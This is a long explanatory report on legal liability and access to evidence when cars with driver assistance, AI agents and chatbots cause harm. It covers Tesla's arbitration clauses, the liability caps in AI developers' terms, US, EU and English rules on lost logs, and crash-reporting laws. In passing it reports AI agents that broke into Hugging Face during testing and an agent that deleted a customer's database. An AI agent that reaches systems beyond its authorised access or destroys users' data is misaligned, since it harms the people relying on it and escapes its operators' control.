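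The arbitration clause does not bind strangers to the contract, such as people hit by someone else's Tesla. Ewing (2022), in *Tesla's Direct Sales Model Helps It Thwart Customer Lawsuits*, notes that such people have sued the company in court. The Benavides verdict came from one of these cases. It is less clear whether the clause binds someone who borrows a Tesla. In Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscription Agreement*, the subscriber accepts the terms for "any other drivers of your vehicle", but a borrower who had never seen those terms would have a good argument against being bound by them.

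### Thousands of buyers, one at a time

Tesla's clause also bars class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that four owners who had sued over Full Self-Driving had to go to arbitration (Carrier Management, 2023). LoSavio could stay in court because he had bought his car before Tesla introduced the clause. In 2024 a second judge, Rita Lin, dismissed his warranty claims but let him argue that Tesla's statements had misled him.

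In August 2025, Lin approved two classes of California buyers: people who bought the software before the clause took effect in May 2017, and later buyers who opted out of it. The classes exclude later buyers who accepted Tesla's terms without opting out. The public version of the order redacts the number who opted out.

Even these buyers lost the right to sue together when a federal appeals court threw out Lin's order in October 2026. The buyers could not show that all of them had seen the statement about the hardware, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Lin had thought it reasonable to infer that people spending thousands of dollars would read the page describing their purchase, since Tesla has no independent dealers and does little conventional advertising. The appeals court did not decide whether the statement was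 false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, and it does not appear to have answered yet.

Opting out therefore does not guarantee a class action, but it preserves the right to sue individually. That right matters more to an owner with a serious injury than to one who wants $10,000 back.

Owners in China and Australia are also suing Tesla. A Beijing court has held a first hearing in a consumer case over Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faceing China Lawsuit Over FSD Feature* (2026). An Australian class action covers self-driving claims, battery range and unexplained braking. In May 2026 the Australian court gave Tesla until the end of July to finish handing over evidence, according to a later revision of Levine's *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025).

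Customers confined to individual arbitration can still put pressure on a company by filing at the same time. Andrew Kirtley, a lawyer for some of the owners in the 2023 case, said he was ready to file thousands of claims. If 1,000 owners' cases each incurred the same fees as Dobin's, Tesla would owe about $8 million before refunding anyone. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers after it had resisted paying the fees its own contract required. The American Arbitration Association has since adopted special rules for mass filings that reduce the initial cost to companies. Mass filing also requires a lawyer to find the customers and vet their claims first.

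### Evidence and public knowledge

Arbitrators can order companies to hand over documents, but they have wide discretion over how much to require, and a customer may not know which logs to request. California law requires both sides in many defective-car lawsuits to exchange certain documents early on, without waiting for a request. In the Ventura ruling, the judge was unsure whether a buyer keeps the right to those documents in arbitration and suggested raising the issue with the arbitrator.

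Awards are also hard for later customers to use, because they generally set no precedent and hearings are private. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Musk, seven senators complained that arbitration had placed a "black box" around drivers' safety concerns. They asked how many customers had opted out of arbitration, how many cases Tesla had settled and how many customers had won. Tesla does not appear to have published the answers.

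The secrecy is only partial. Dobin wrote about his case on a blog, and California requires arbitration providers to publish basic data on consumer cases. Using the American Arbitration Association's figures, Ewing counted 21 consumer complaints against Tesla between the end of 2017 and late 2022, with awards totalling $280,000, or about $13,000 per complaint. By comparison, Ford agreed in 2019 to pay $17 million to owners who had complained about their cars' entertainment systems. AOinform's *Иски против Tesla не доходят до суда из-за одного пункта в договоре* (2026), a Russian summary of Jalopnik's reporting, says Tesla quietly resolved 920 consumer claims over ten years. The two counts probably measure different things, and even the higher one is small for a company that has sold millions of cars.

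Regulators can ask about arbitration directly. For one NHTSA inquiry in 2025, Tesla reported 76 consumer complaints and 41 service visits, but no arbitrations or lawsuits. Some of those complaints were probably minor or unfounded. But a regulator that looked only at formal cases would have found none, so the company's complaint files matter more than its arbitration record.

### Do companies that arbitrate often do better?

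A company may face hundreds of arbitrations, while most customers will never have more than one. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) examined the effect of this difference in experience in about 9,000 disputes between investors and brokerage firms. Each side could strike names from a randomly generated list of arbitrators, and the firms knew better which ones to strike. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 40% more likely to be selected than those who tended to favour consumers.

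That mechanism may not operate in Tesla's cases, because the American Arbitration Association itself usually appoints the arbitrator in consumer disputes. But *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2015), a study of nearly 5,000 of the association's consumer cases, also found that the companies that arbitrated most often did particularly well.

Biased arbitrators are only one possible reason for experienced companies' advantage in arbitration. Drahozal and Zyontz (2010), in *An Empirical Study of AAA Consumer Arbitrations*, found signs of the same advantage in 301 cases but attributed it to these companies settling the claims they expected to lose. As with court verdicts, the cases left to decide would then mostly favour the company, even if the arbitrator were fair. Customers who settle may also do well.

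The same study supports the usual defence of arbitration, that it is quick and cheap. Cases took about seven months on average. Consumers won something in 53% of the cases they brought, with an average award of roughly $19,000. Dobin waited about a year for his hearing, while LoSavio, who sued in September 2022, had still not gone to trial four years later.

Class actions often pay individuals very little. A 2015 study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that class settlements over financial products had paid, or were due to pay, at least $1.1 billion to 34 million people, or about $32 each. A customer with a $10,000 claim and clear documents may therefore be better off in arbitration. Class actions are more useful to people who would never bring a claim over $32, or who could not afford the expert needed to prove a larger one. The strongest objection to Tesla's clause is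 that customers must choose between the two within 30 days of signing, before they know which kind of claim they will have.

### What AI software contracts promise

Software companies promise much less than carmakers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied their consumer chatbots "as is", without the usual warranties that a product will work properly or suit the customer's purpose. OpenAI limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic set the same limit but counted only six months of payments. OpenAI required US customers to arbitrate disputes unless they opted out within 30 days, while Anthropic's terms provided for disputes to be heard in court in San Francisco.

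Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for an agent that deletes $5,000 worth of files. The limit on compensation would be $240 under OpenAI's formula and $120 under Anthropic's. The customer would first have to show that the company owed anything, which the disclaimers make difficult. Business customers can negotiate, but their contracts commonly limit liability to about a year's fees.

OpenAI's terms made payments non-refundable unless the law required otherwise. Under terms like these, a refund after a failure, like the one Replit promised Jason Lemkin, depends largely on the company's goodwill.

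The terms also leave most of an agent's mistakes with the customer. Anthropic warned customers that its software's actions might contain errors or have unintended results, and told them to check those actions before relying on them, though checking every action would defeat much of the purpose of an agent. There is a reasonable argument for leaving the loss with customers, since they decide which files and accounts the agent can reach, but the developer determines how reliably it follows instructions. This is the problem Cooper and Ross described, and their answer was to share the loss. Under a $120 cap, the developer bears very little of it.

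Developers have also relied on these terms after serious harm. In its reply to the Raine family, OpenAI cited a provision that users rely on ChatGPT at their own risk. At a US Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother testified that the chatbot company Character.AI had forced her into arbitration over harm to her son. She said the company relied on a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Character.AI denied offering her $100 or claiming that its liability in her case was limited to that amount. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits for personal injury, and a minor can usually void a contract. But a family may have to spend months arguing about the contract before anyone considers the chatbot's role in the harm.

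Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend many of their business customers against copyright claims over what the software produced, and to pay any resulting damages. The customer usually has to let the vendor control the defence, which is normal when the vendor is paying. Both want to win, but their interests can diverge if records of how the vendor trained its model would clear the customer but expose the vendor to other lawsuits.

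These promises may also let a vendor refuse to pay if the customer switched off the vendor's filters, altered the output or should have known that the output copied someone's work. The vendor's own logs may hold the evidence of whether the filters were on, so a customer facing a copyright suit could be in the same position as a BYD owner waiting to hear whether the software or the driver was to blame.

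## Court rules for missing or withheld evidence

When a dispute reaches court and the developer's log is missing, the judge has to decide which side the gap should count against. An English court faced a similar problem in Armory v Delamirie (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The jury could not value stones it had never seen, so the chief justice told it to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

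Lawyers call this an adverse inference, a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. It is easier to justify against a dishonest goldsmith than against a developer whose software deleted a log on schedule. US federal courts, the European Union and England approach this problem differently.

### Lost data in US federal courts

In US federal courts, a company has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A letter from the claimant's lawyer is enough, and a serious injury alone may be enough. Before then, the company can generally delete its records unless another law requires it to keep them.

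Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, rewritten in 2015, covers electronic data that a party loses after this duty begins. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the data and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge might let the claimant tell the jury about the loss, or stop the developer from presenting certain evidence.

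An adverse inference requires a finding that the party that lost the data acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". With that finding, the judge can also decide the whole case against that party. Negligence is not enough, so the "negligent failure" that the judge found in Benavides would not have supported an adverse inference even if the crash data had been permanently lost.

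Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian on 1 March, and the company's software deletes every log after 30 days.

| Before the deletion on 31 March | Likely result in federal court |
|---|---|
| Nobody complains, and the company has no reason to expect a lawsuit | No duty to keep the log, so no penalty |
| The pedestrian's lawyer writes on 15 March, but nobody remembers to stop the deletion | Measures to cure the harm to her case |
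| The lawyer writes, and a manager lets the deletion run to get rid of the log | An adverse inference, or even judgment against the company |

The rule's drafters had good reasons for requiring intent. Some federal courts had allowed an adverse inference for negligence, and companies complained that they were storing huge amounts of data in case somebody sued. The drafters also reasoned that a party that loses data by accident may have lost evidence in its own favour. Carelessness is weak evidence of what a log contained, just as silence was weaker evidence in the earlier numerical example when the developer had lost more of its logs. But only the company, not the pedestrian, could have kept the log.

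### Why intent is hard to prove

With automatic deletion, a log may be destroyed without anyone deciding to destroy it. An engineer may have set the 30-day limit years earlier for every customer, perhaps to protect their privacy. The pedestrian would have to show that someone at the company knew about her claim, knew that the deletion was still running, and left it on so that she could not use the log. The best evidence of this would be in the company's internal messages, which it may also delete automatically, or in its discussions with its lawyers, which are usually confidential.

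Judges can infer from circumstances that a party destroyed evidence intentionally. In WeRide v. Kun Huang (2020), a dispute between self-driving car companies, the defendant AllRide kept a setting that deleted emails after 90 days, even after the court had issued an injunction against the company. AllRide also wiped email accounts and moved staff to an app with disappearing messages. The judge imposed the harshest available penalty by ruling against the defendants without a trial.

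In antitrust litigation over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep employees' chats from its opponents. Google had a duty to preserve evidence but let employees decide whether to save their chats, many of which otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. In 2023 he told the jury in Epic Games' case that it could assume the deleted chats would have hurt Google.

In both cases the companies kept deleting messages long after litigation had begun, and there was other evidence of their intent. A claimant whose only evidence is a routine 30-day retention limit has a much weaker argument. The simplest protection is to write to the developer immediately and list the records it should keep. The developer will then find it hard to claim that it did not expect a lawsuit, but this helps only claimants who know which records exist.

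Rule 37(e) does not apply in state courts, where many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are pending. Some states are easier on claimants than the federal rule is. In Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica (2015), New York's highest court accepted that negligent loss of evidence can justify an adverse inference.

### A disclosure order in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, gives claimants more help. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

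Suppose the robot hits the pedestrian in Munich. Under Article 9, she has to sue and present enough facts and evidence, such as a hospital report and a witness who saw the robot speed up, to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. The preamble mentions documents that a defendant must create by compiling what it already has, so the company might have to turn its sensor data into a readable timeline.

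The company may object that the log contains trade secrets. The judge must consider this, but can often protect the secrets without refusing disclosure. The preamble suggests limiting who may read the documents or attend the hearing, and giving other people only redacted copies. The company can also ask for evidence that the pedestrian holds, such as video on her phone.

If the company does not disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the robot was defective. The pedestrian doesn't have to prove why the company refused, which is the main difference from Rule 37(e). The court also presumes that the defect caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. The company can still rebut either presumption.

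A claimant may get the log and still be unable to explain what went wrong. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that what she is trying to prove is likely and that she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The European Union gives the example of a claim about an AI system, where the claimant need not explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. This rule could matter a great deal in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability.

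The directive also lets an insurer that has paid the pedestrian take over her claim, so independent insurers can use these rules to obtain a developer's data. A court may treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, although it is unclear how this would apply to versions of an AI model. Article 15 bars companies from limiting their liability under the directive by contract, so a chatbot developer could not rely on a $120 cap if its software had injured someone.

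### If the company has already deleted the log

The presumption that follows a refusal to disclose is less effective when the log no longer exists. The company can disclose only evidence it has, so it could truthfully answer that its software deleted the log on 31 March, and a court might not treat that as a failure to disclose. A company that kept a damaging log and refused to produce it could therefore be worse off than one that deleted it early.

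The directive partly covers this gap. If safety law requires a product to be able to log its operation and it can't, the court presumes the product is defective. But a robot that recorded everything and deleted it after 30 days might still comply, depending on how long the law requires the company to keep the log.

The pedestrian could also argue that the missing log makes her claim excessively difficult to prove. The directive puts the words "in particular" before technical complexity, which suggests that other difficulties also count. She would still have to show that a defect was likely, using evidence such as witnesses, video or similar accidents. How far courts will accept this argument is an important open question.

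### The deadline and the national laws

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service from that day. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old rules covered only products from before that date, so neither set of rules covered products first sold on the day itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December".

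Many countries were late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at a firm that defends manufacturers, reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. On 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's draft. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds that Bulgaria had not sent its draft to parliament by 27 November, but that the draft would apply retroactively if adopted late.

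These delays could affect claimants because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a country has turned it into national law. Until then, someone injured in that country may have to rely on its old law. Where the old law's wording allows, judges should interpret it in line with the directive.

National laws may also differ. The directive is supposed to set the same level of protection everywhere, but the drafts in Finland and Sweden drop the word "excessive" from the test for difficult cases. Lanphear and colleagues argue that this could make the presumption easier to obtain and encourage claimants to sue where the rules favour them. They doubt that the directive permits the change.

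### Old products and lost money

The new rules will reach most cars slowly. A car that went on sale in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure order or presumptions. A later software update can bring the car under the new rules only if it is a substantial modification, for example if it changes the car's purpose and creates a hazard that the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment. Routine updates don't qualify, so manufacturers will have a reason to describe their updates as routine.

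The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries, but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear their AI agents' losses. The columnist whose agent bought expensive eggs would have no claim under the directive. Neither would Jason Lemkin for his deleted database, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Both would have to rely on contract law or another national rule.

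Chatbots raise a further difficulty because the preamble counts software as a product but not information. A developer might argue that a harmful answer is information, like the text of a book. A family could reply that the defect was in the software, which kept producing such answers for a suicidal teenager. The family's argument seems stronger, but Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that courts still have to work out when software errors justify compensation.

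### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled some of these gaps. It would have helped people who claimed that a developer or a business using AI was at fault.

| | Product Liability Directive | Proposed AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | A defective product, without proof of fault | Fault under national law |
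| Who can claim | Injured people, or those who take over their claims | People and businesses |
| Purely financial loss | Not covered | Covered if national law allows it |
| Disclosure order | After the claimant has sued | Also before suing, for high-risk AI systems |
| Order to preserve evidence | Left to national law | Available for high-risk AI systems |
| If the defendant refuses | The court presumes a defect | The court presumes a breach of the duty of care |

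The power to order preservation would have been particularly useful, because a claimant could have asked a court to stop a developer from deleting its logs. If the developer disobeyed, the presumption would have applied. But the proposal would still have required claimants to prove fault in many cases, and its strongest provisions covered only systems that EU law classifies as high-risk.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. In October 2026, parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued in the European Parliament over whether to bring it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone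 charger innovative and that people hold its manufacturer liable.

Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover AI testing and development. Her concern followed an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Product Liability Directive applies once a product goes on the market or into service, so it might not help someone harmed by a model still in testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should be responsible for harm an AI system causes before its commercial release.

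Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on simplifying the EU's AI Act, replied that the Act already provided a full rulebook and accused the socialists and Greens of living on another planet. Her objection has some force, since companies must already follow several overlapping laws. But the AI Act mainly sets safety rules for companies' systems. It doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation, and parts of it were not yet in force.

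### Industry's objections

Manufacturers' lawyers expect the new rules to encourage speculative claims. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out that a claimant needs only a "plausible" claim to obtain a disclosure order, and that the directive does not define the term. The law firm also expects litigation funders and consumer groups to bring more cases. A company might settle a weak claim because searching its logs would cost more than settling. The directive's preamble limits this risk by warning courts against non-specific searches for irrelevant information. In most European countries, the losing side also has to pay at least some of the winner's legal costs.

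Companies also worry that trade secrets will leak. Jones Day argues that Dutch safeguards for confidential information are too weak or do not apply automatically. This is a reasonable complaint about Dutch procedure, and other countries could avoid the problem by adopting the measures the preamble lists.

The most serious objection is that companies could be liable without proof. Jones Day warns that makers of complex products will have to prove their products are safe before anyone has proved a defect, and says Sweden sees the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice. The objection overstates the rule for complex cases, because a claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. A company can also avoid the presumption that follows a refusal to disclose evidence by handing the evidence over.

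But a developer that discloses everything can still face the presumption in a complex case. To rebut it, the developer might have to explain why an AI model behaved as it did, which even the model's builders may be unable to do. Some developers will therefore pay for losses they did not cause. The argument for accepting this is that the developer chose to sell a system it could not explain, and can spread the cost across all its customers.

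### England's presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, which favours whoever relies on it. From the 1980s, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records in a criminal trial. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then applied to computers an older presumption that mechanical devices work properly.

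The presumption saves time when nobody has a real reason to doubt a machine. A shop should not have to call an engineer to prove that its till had the right time. But complex software can contain faults that appear only under certain conditions, and the people who could find evidence of them are often the ones relying on the software.

This had terrible consequences in the Post Office Horizon cases. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office began to introduce it in 1999 to record branch transactions. Subpostmasters owned many of the branches and ran them as independent businesses. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often accused the subpostmaster of theft or false accounting. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office, brought cases against more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015.

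A subpostmaster could see the shortfall on a screen but usually could not find out its cause. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and a log of known errors, and the Post Office decided what to request from Fujitsu and what to disclose. Before her trial, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more information about the system. A jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

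In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Post Office had initially resisted disclosing the log of known errors. In Hamilton v Post Office (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect required defendants to prove that no money was missing. In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more convictions.

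The presumption was only partly to blame. The Post Office had a duty to disclose evidence that helped defendants, and proper disclosure would have given many of them grounds to challenge Horizon. The presumption made the Post Office's failures to disclose far more damaging, because courts assumed there was no fault when a defendant had no evidence of one.

In 2019 the Post Office settled with the 555 claimants for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. The following year it opened the first compensation scheme, for other subpostmasters who had repaid false shortfalls. A panel of outside experts recommended awards, but the Post Office ran the scheme, and applicants initially received no funding for legal help with their applications. A parliamentary committee later called for the Post Office to have no role in compensation. The government paid for most of the scheme,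 so the Post Office had less to gain from low offers than a developer paying with its own money would. But it still had its reputation to protect, and many applicants had little reason to trust it.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was still in force when the consultation closed in April. The ministry asked only about criminal trials, so a change limited to those trials would not directly help someone suing an AI developer. In a civil case, the claimant can ask for disclosure, and the judge can still draw an adverse inference like the one in Armory. But if the delivery company produced a log showing that its robot had been stationary, the pedestrian would need some evidence that the log was wrong.

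The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists have proposed a compromise. A party relying on a computer's records would first have to disclose what it knew about the system's faults, including error logs and records of changes. If these revealed a serious problem, the party would have to prove that the system had been reliable enough. This should take very little work for the shop's till, but in the Horizon cases the Post Office would have had to produce Fujitsu's error log before a court relied on the shortfall.

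## Legal rights to obtain logs

A court can order a developer to disclose a log, but usually only after the claimant has sued. Someone deciding whether a lawsuit is worth the money needs the log earlier. Several laws provide access without a lawsuit, but most give it to regulators, and the few that give it directly to claimants mainly help the product's owner.

Two hypothetical cases show the differences. In the first, a car using driver assistance hits a cyclist, and both she and the car's owner want to know what the software did. In the second, a chatbot wrongly tells a man he can stop taking his blood thinner, and he has a stroke.

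| Law | Who can ask | For what data | How soon and in what form | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Owner or renter of a connected product | Raw and lightly processed data that the maker can readily obtain | Without undue delay, machine-readable | The user, or an insurer or other third party the user chooses |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The person the data describes | Personal data | Usually one month, as a copy | That person |
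| EU AI Act: logs | Regulators | Logs of high-risk systems | On request, no single format | Regulators |
| EU AI Act: incidents | Nobody has to ask | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, as a report | Regulators |
| US Driver Privacy Act | Owner or lessee | Event data recorder | When someone reads the device, in a standard format | Owner, or anyone with the owner's consent or a court order |
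| UN Regulation 157 | Depends on national law | When automated driving switched on or off or asked for help | Through a standard interface in the car | Depends on national law |
| China's GB 44497 | Depends on other Chinese law | Automated driving data around a crash | Read from the car's recorder | Depends on other Chinese law |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Mainly regulators | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Regulators, possibly insurers |
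| US Standing General Order | Nobody has to ask | Crashes involving driving software | Five days or monthly, on a web form | The regulator; the public gets a redacted version |
| US defect investigation | The regulator | Logs, video, timelines, internal tests | By the date in its letter | The regulator; the public gets what isn't confidential |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody has to ask | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | State officials |
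| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nobody has to ask | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State officials |

### The EU Data Act

The car's owner has the strongest right under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It covers products that collect data about their own use and can transmit it. The maker must give this data for free to the product's user, meaning anyone who owns, rents or leases it. Article 5, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also lets a user have the data sent to a third party at the same quality the maker has.

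The owner could therefore send the car's data to an engineer or an insurer. Lemonade gets Tesla's data through an agreement between the two companies, but an insurer in the EU needs only its customer's request. The carmaker can charge the insurer a reasonable fee for the data.

The law's main weakness for claimants is that it excludes conclusions software draws from the data. The preamble's example is information from "sensor fusion", in which proprietary software combines readings from several sensors. The owner could get data on the car's speed, steering and braking, which might prove that it didn't brake, but probably not data showing whether the software had detected a cyclist ahead. Tesla could have cited such an exclusion to withhold the augmented video in Benavides.

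The law covers only data that the maker designed to be retrievable, and it does not require the maker to record more or to keep what it has. The maker can also refuse a request in exceptional cases if it shows that disclosing trade secrets would very probably cause it serious economic damage. The user can complain to a national authority about a refusal.

Another provision forbids users from exploiting gaps in the technology that protects a maker's data. An owner in the EU who hired a specialist to recover data from a wrecked car, as the Benavides claimants did, might be accused of breaking the law, even if the maker had wrongly said that no data existed.

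The cyclist has no rights under the Data Act, because she isn't a user of the car. The owner could choose the cyclist's lawyer as the third party, but may not want to if the data could show that the driver was at fault. The man with the stroke has no rights under the Act either, because a chatbot on a website is not a connected product. The Act does cover voice assistants that control connected products, such as the assistant in a car.

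### Requests for personal data

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is more useful to him. Anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. He could ask for his conversations and probably for any labels the developer's safety software attached to them, because the law counts conclusions about a person as personal data. The right does not cover other users' conversations or tests of how the model answers medical questions.

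This right also covers some people who have no relationship with the company. If the car's cameras filmed the cyclist, the footage is arguably her personal data, and she could give the carmaker the time and place of the crash so it could find the recording. The carmaker might reply that it can't identify her or that it never received the video. But a request costs her nothing, and she would at least have the company's answer in writing before any lawsuit.

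The GDPR stops protecting a person's data at death, so a family's access to the logs depends on national rules, which vary. This is a serious gap because families have brought many of the lawsuits over chatbots on behalf of someone who died. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection. Companies could use such a rule against someone seeking evidence for a claim.

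### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The developer and the business using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Regulators can demand these logs, but an injured person can't. The Act does give people a right to an explanation when a business uses certain high-risk systems to make an important decision about them, such as refusing a loan.

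A developer must also report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The developer investigates the incident, which creates a conflict of interest, but the Act requires it to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying these duties were in force by 29 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The duty to report incidents depends on the same definition of high risk, so it should have little practical effect before then. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

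The AI Act's logging rules would help little in either hypothetical case. They don't apply directly to cars, which have their own safety legislation, and a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system.

However, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed gives them 10 days to report a death after learning that a model was involved, and 15 days to report a serious injury. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). It also opened an online complaint tool, which the man could use to report a suspected breach of the Act. The AI Office could then question the developer but would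 not have to tell him what it learned.

### Recorders in cars

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court order to retrieve it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and anonymised research. A separate regulation requires carmakers to ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. An insurer that writes off a car and takes ownership of the wreck usually acquires the data too, but the owner can keep a copy by having the recorder read before the transfer.

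The Act does not cover the much more detailed data on the carmaker's servers. The cyclist would need the owner's consent or a court order even to get the recorder's data.

The EU takes almost the opposite approach. All new cars have had to carry a recorder since July 2024, but the law requiring them treats the data as anonymous material that national authorities can use for accident research. It gives neither the owner nor the cyclist a right to the data, though the owner may have a stronger claim under the Data Act.

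Recorders for automated driving capture the facts that matter most in a dispute over whether the person or the system was driving. UN Regulation 157, which many countries have adopted for cars that drive themselves on motorways, requires a device that records when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. The device must store at least 2,500 of these events, or about six months of use. Its timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, but a car at 60 km/h travels 17 metres in that time, which could decide whether the driver had a fair chance to avoid the crash.

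China's standard GB 44497, in force since January 2026, also requires recorders in cars with automated driving, and these store more about the crash, including the car's surroundings. The standard does not give an injured person a right to the recorded data. Both rules cover only systems that let the driver look away, so they would not apply to BYD's city navigation or to the car that hit the cyclist. In September 2025 China published a draft standard for driver assistance that includes recording requirements.

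The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers only vehicles that can drive themselves. In 2022 the Law Commissions, the official bodies that designed the scheme, recommended that companies keep crash data for 39 months and give insurers the data they need to decide claims fairly. That would suit British law, under which an insurer pays the victim of a self-driving car first and can then pursue the manufacturer. But the Act leaves the details of recording and sharing to regulations, and the government did not plan to have the full system working until the second half of 2027.

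### US crash reports

US carmakers have had to report crashes involving driver assistance since 2021. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and someone died, someone was taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, or an airbag inflated. Companies that report late or untruthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

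A report that the system was "engaged" doesn't prove that the software was driving at impact, because the order's definition includes crashes in which the driver tried to turn the system on and it didn't turn on.

The 2025 version reduced what companies must report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend about 19,200 hours a year on reports, down from about 31,300. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle was towed, although they still must for self-driving vehicles. Minor damage to self-driving vehicles now goes into monthly reports, and some of it doesn't have to be reported. An owner whose car was wrecked without an injury or airbag deployment may therefore find no federal record of the crash.

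Some commenters asked the agency to require independent verification of the reports, including tamper-evident records. The agency declined, saying that verification would add costs and delay reports it needs while the evidence is fresh. It compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and can investigate further. This approach is reasonable for an early warning system, but a claimant should treat the reports as the manufacturer's own account.

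The order also depends on what a company learns about its crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned about one from social media two weeks later, and about the other a month later, when federal investigators called. Its data programme was not designed to send crash data. Tesla's cars do send crash data, so Tesla learns about more of its crashes and has to report them. The order therefore creates a poor incentive, because a company that learns about fewer of its crashes, as Ford did, has less to report.

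### What Tesla redacts

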